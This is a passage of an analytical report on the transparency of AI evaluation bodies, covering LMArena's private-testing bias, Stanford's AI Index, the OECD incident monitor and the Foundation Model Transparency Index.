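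Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, so a company can gain more by trying versions that really differ.

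The researchers' simulation put the gain from testing 20 versions at about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten versions. The operators objected to an earlier form of this simulation in *Feedback on Figure 7*. They argued that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary. They also argued that the simulation confused picking a version that was lucky, which is a bias, with picking one that users prefer, which a benchmark is partly meant to help companies do.

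That distinction is fair, but it doesn't remove the second kind of gain. The version that wins on the site is the one visitors like best, and they may like a friendly tone or a long answer as much as a correct one. Meta, for example, had just entered a version of Llama 4 that was, in the operators' words quoted by Willison (2025), "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that differed from the one it released for download. The operators said that Meta should have made this clearer.

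### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the findings. It estimated the bias from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is consistent with the larger figure for identical copies above, because more votes mean less noise. LMArena added that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. It does shrink, but if the old votes still count, another 3,000 would only halve it.

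They also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. This is true, but choosing the best of several noisy scores is what causes the bias. Their objection to the training experiment is stronger, because the experiment used a fixed list of questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show that a developer could double its share of real users' votes.

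One of the disagreements is mostly about what counts as an "open" model. LMArena complained that the researchers put open models' share of the data at 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The researchers' total is 38.6% when it also includes models that people can download but whose makers keep other parts private.

Both sides are partly right about secrecy. LMArena had published a policy in March 2024 covering tests of unreleased models, and it said that any company could submit as many as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions at once. Until then, companies that had not thought to ask were at a disadvantage. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by the operators' first response, which stressed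 that they published only the released model's score. He thought this missed the main complaint, that companies could try dozens of versions and leave the other scores unpublished.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations: publish every score, limit the number of private versions (to three at a time, for example), retire open and closed models at equal rates, show models to users more fairly, and list every retired model. The operators have adopted some of these. By September 2025 LMArena had a public list of retired models and marked the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in, but it still showed high-scoring models more often. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gave models a "typically uniform" chance of being shown, with exceptions for new and leading models. A company that wants a score at launch for a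 model not yet publicly available elsewhere must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. Since July 2025 the site has kept a dated log of changes to its methods.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits the two most important recommendations. Companies can still test several versions in private, with no fixed limit, and can withdraw one before its score has settled. Arena presents this as openness because the public can vote on versions that companies would otherwise compare behind closed doors, but it sends the results to the companies without publishing them.

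There may be good reasons not to publish the scores of products that a company never releases, but Arena could at least show, next to each model's score, how many versions its developer tested beforehand. Arena already has this number because it runs the tests itself, whereas EFSA needs companies to report their studies in advance. Readers could then disregard a ten-point lead if the leading model was the best of 27 versions and its rival's developer had tested only one.

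## AI observatories: Stanford and the OECD

Unlike Arena, which gets its data from its visitors' votes, an observatory mostly collects data that others have produced, such as test scores, company announcements and news reports. It turns these into indicators that it updates every month or year. Journalists and officials then repeat the indicators, often without the accompanying notes.

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), covered a year's progress on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark in which OpenAI had found many faults. It reported a rise from 60% to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline". In April 2026, The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reported a jump from 60 to nearly 100 percent and left out the baseline. A reader would assume that models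 now solved almost every problem, but the best reported score two months earlier was 80.9%. Stanford is partly to blame, because its list of takeaways doesn't give the human baseline either.

### How open the AI Index is

Stanford has published the AI Index since 2017, and the 2026 edition covers topics including research, investment and public opinion. Each chart cites its source, and the data and images are in a public folder, so readers can redraw the charts without requesting the data. The licence lets people share the report but not altered versions of it.

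The data in the AI Index's files often comes from other organizations. The count of notable models, for example, comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models for their technical advances, historical importance or citations. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of the AI Index, warns that this list is not a census. The UN panel took its figure for the private sector's share of notable models from the AI Index, so an official who wants to check that figure has to trace it through Stanford to Epoch AI.

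Stanford names the 18 members of the steering committee and their employers. Five have ties to companies: Jack Clark (a co-founder of Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). Virginia Dignum, who helped write the Umeå criticism of the UN panel, is also a member. Stanford also lists contributors by chapter, which is more detail than the UN panel gives. Manyika is listed under the chapters on the economy and science, Niebles and Shoham under the one on technical performance, and Clark under none. The list doesn't show what each person did or what shares they own.

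The 2026 edition shows its funders only as logos, without amounts. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, an outside summary, identifies them as Google, OpenAI, Infosys, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the data company Quid. This is probably right, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024), an earlier edition, lists all of them except Infosys as supporting partners. Google and OpenAI therefore support a publication that compares their models with their rivals', and Quid also supplies data for it. Nothing suggests that any funder influenced a number, but Stanford calls the Index independent, and the amounts would help readers judge that claim. The report does disclose that its writers used ChatGPT and Claude for copy-editing.

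### Tracing one number

According to one of the 2026 edition's main takeaways, documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The bold heading above it omits the word "documented" and describes incidents as "rising sharply".

The figure of 362 for 2025 comes from the AI Incident Database, which was launched in 2020 and is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Human editors review each submission and decide whether AI was involved enough to include it. An outsider can count the entries for 2025 but may well get a different number, because the editors keep adding cases, including some from earlier years. Stanford HAI warns about this in a footnote. The note under the chart gives a year but not the day of the count, so an outsider would need a copy of the database from the right day to reproduce the exact figure, but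 could check the trend without one.

It is much harder to tell whether AI did 55% more harm. The count could also rise because more people used AI, newspapers took more interest in it, or more readers sent in cases. In a survey by the Index and the consulting firm McKinsey, included in the same chapter, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey therefore gives some evidence that incidents are increasing, but not that they are spreading to more organisations.

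Stanford HAI compares the database's count with one from the OECD and notes that both rose sharply. Both counts depend heavily on journalists, so their agreement is weaker evidence of growing harm than it seems. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI, both counts would probably rise even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

### How the OECD finds incidents in the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software finds both:

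1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the events tagged with AI-related subjects, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If one newspaper reports an injury and two others write only about the danger, the event becomes a hazard.
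4. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles in prominent outlets, and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event.

This is a clear account, and naming the models is good practice. But it doesn't include the models' instructions or an estimate of how often they are wrong. An outsider would need both to repeat the work, as well as Event Registry's data and the same versions of OpenAI's models. The choice of models is also slightly awkward, because the news they sort includes stories about OpenAI. The OECD could check for favouritism by running a sample through another company's model and publishing the differences.

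The OECD admits that the monitor probably captures only some of the world's incidents, that nobody there verifies what the newspapers wrote, and that some incidents are counted twice. The software attaches new articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to become separate events, so a lawsuit two weeks after an accident could count as a second incident. The four-day limit also makes corrections difficult. The software writes the summary when it adds the event, so if a newspaper retracts its story a week later, the entry will probably stay as it was.

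The method page doesn't discuss language. Stanford HAI calls the monitor multilingual, but it could still take most of its articles from a few languages. The method page also gives two different daily totals, around 10 incidents or hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another. The monitor recently averaged 326 incidents a month, or about 11 a day, so perhaps the larger figure includes hazards and the smaller one doesn't.

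The OECD changed its software in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events with the new method. It keeps the old method online in its *Event Registry data*, which helps anyone comparing the two. The chart in Stanford's AI Index runs from 2020 to January 2026, so it covers periods before and after the change. If the older events still had their old labels when Stanford took the data, some of the rise on the chart could come from the new software.

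The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the same data more carefully. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how each theme's share of the coverage changes. News data are much better for measuring these changes than for measuring how much harm AI is doing.

### People or software

The OECD's monitor finds nearly as many incidents in an average month as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the database's editors produce better records but work more slowly, and their cases lean towards English-language media and highly visible events. Stanford uses the database as its main source because the database's records are more stable.

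The database is also easier to correct. An editor can return to an old case when the facts change, and someone who disputes a case can argue with a person. Its operators have also tried classifying incidents with software. The tool in the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* stores a short justification for every decision, so that someone who finds a mistake can look for its cause. The model that makes the decision also writes the justification, which may not be the real reason, but this is more than the OECD promises on its method page. The tool's developers admit that it still misclassifies some incidents.

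The monitor is more useful as an early warning, and the database as a record to cite. Neither covers harm that no journalist or contributor heard about. The OECD plans to add direct submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would help cover cases that newspapers didn't consider newsworthy.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Other facts about AI are held by the companies that develop it, and Stanford researchers have tried to measure how much of this information is public. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored the transparency of companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run, and aimed to encourage them to disclose more.

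*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour, 30 cover the model and its testing, and 36 cover its use and effects. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and the team compiled reports for the other six from public information.

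| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

These averages exaggerate how much companies changed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as in 2023, but companies could now submit reports, which revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. These disclosures account for much of the 21-point rise, though they were a real gain for the public. In 2025 the team replaced many of the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), raised the bar for several of them. It also added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which share the lowest score of 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, so roughly half of the fall comes from scoring different companies.

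Some of the decline is real. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six. AI21 Labs, the third most transparent company in 2025, no longer discloses the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it disclosed in 2024. As a group, the 13 companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how that use affects the economy.

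A checklist like this has weaknesses. Every indicator counts the same, so a company gets one point for naming its cloud provider and one for letting outsiders reproduce its tests for dangerous abilities. IBM's 95 points don't mean its models are safe, because a company can score well by fully describing bad practices. University researchers also can't inspect a data centre to check a company's energy figure. Some points would be unwise to collect, because a detailed account of how a company protects its models from theft might help someone steal them.

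A low score may also partly reflect a company's reluctance to fill in the form, since Wan and colleagues found that companies did considerably better if they wrote their own reports. Reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic didn't submit a report and still disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, plus some things OpenAI didn't. Nguyen's worry about experts who adopt a measure as their goal applies here too. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reason to aim higher.

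The index's team handles its own conflicts of interest well. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. A note on the paper's first page gives the date, explains that the team had already finalized the scores by then, and names the colleague who reviewed his work.

### Facts that only developers have

According to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests whose results it reports. An assessment body could therefore publish its questions, code, funding and minutes, which would let readers check its work, and still be unable to tell them whether a model had been trained on the answers.

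Estimates can hide how little a company discloses. One of the AI Index's takeaways is an estimate that training xAI's Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Such a precise figure could be mistaken for a measurement, but xAI is one of the two least transparent companies in the transparency index. When AI21 Labs still published the emissions from training its own model, it gave a range of 2 to 300 tons. An outsider's estimate needs a wide margin of error wherever people quote it, because even a developer with its own electricity records was that unsure.

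Safety testing has similar gaps. Stanford HAI compared the published results of seven leading models and found that nearly all the developers reported scores on shared tests of ability, but most results for shared tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness were missing. The companies run their own safety tests but rarely report the results in a form that allows comparison. In *Responsible AI* (2026), Stanford HAI concedes that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability don't exist. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* argues that the AI Index should also measure whether independent researchers can access training and evaluation data. That would at least measure the problem without relying on the companies' goodwill.

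Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about many of these subjects, and suggest that governments consider intervening. Europe already requires food companies to hand over their studies. The early evidence for softer rules in AI is modest. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mostly because they revealed more about matters such as their usage policies. They may already have been more open before they signed.
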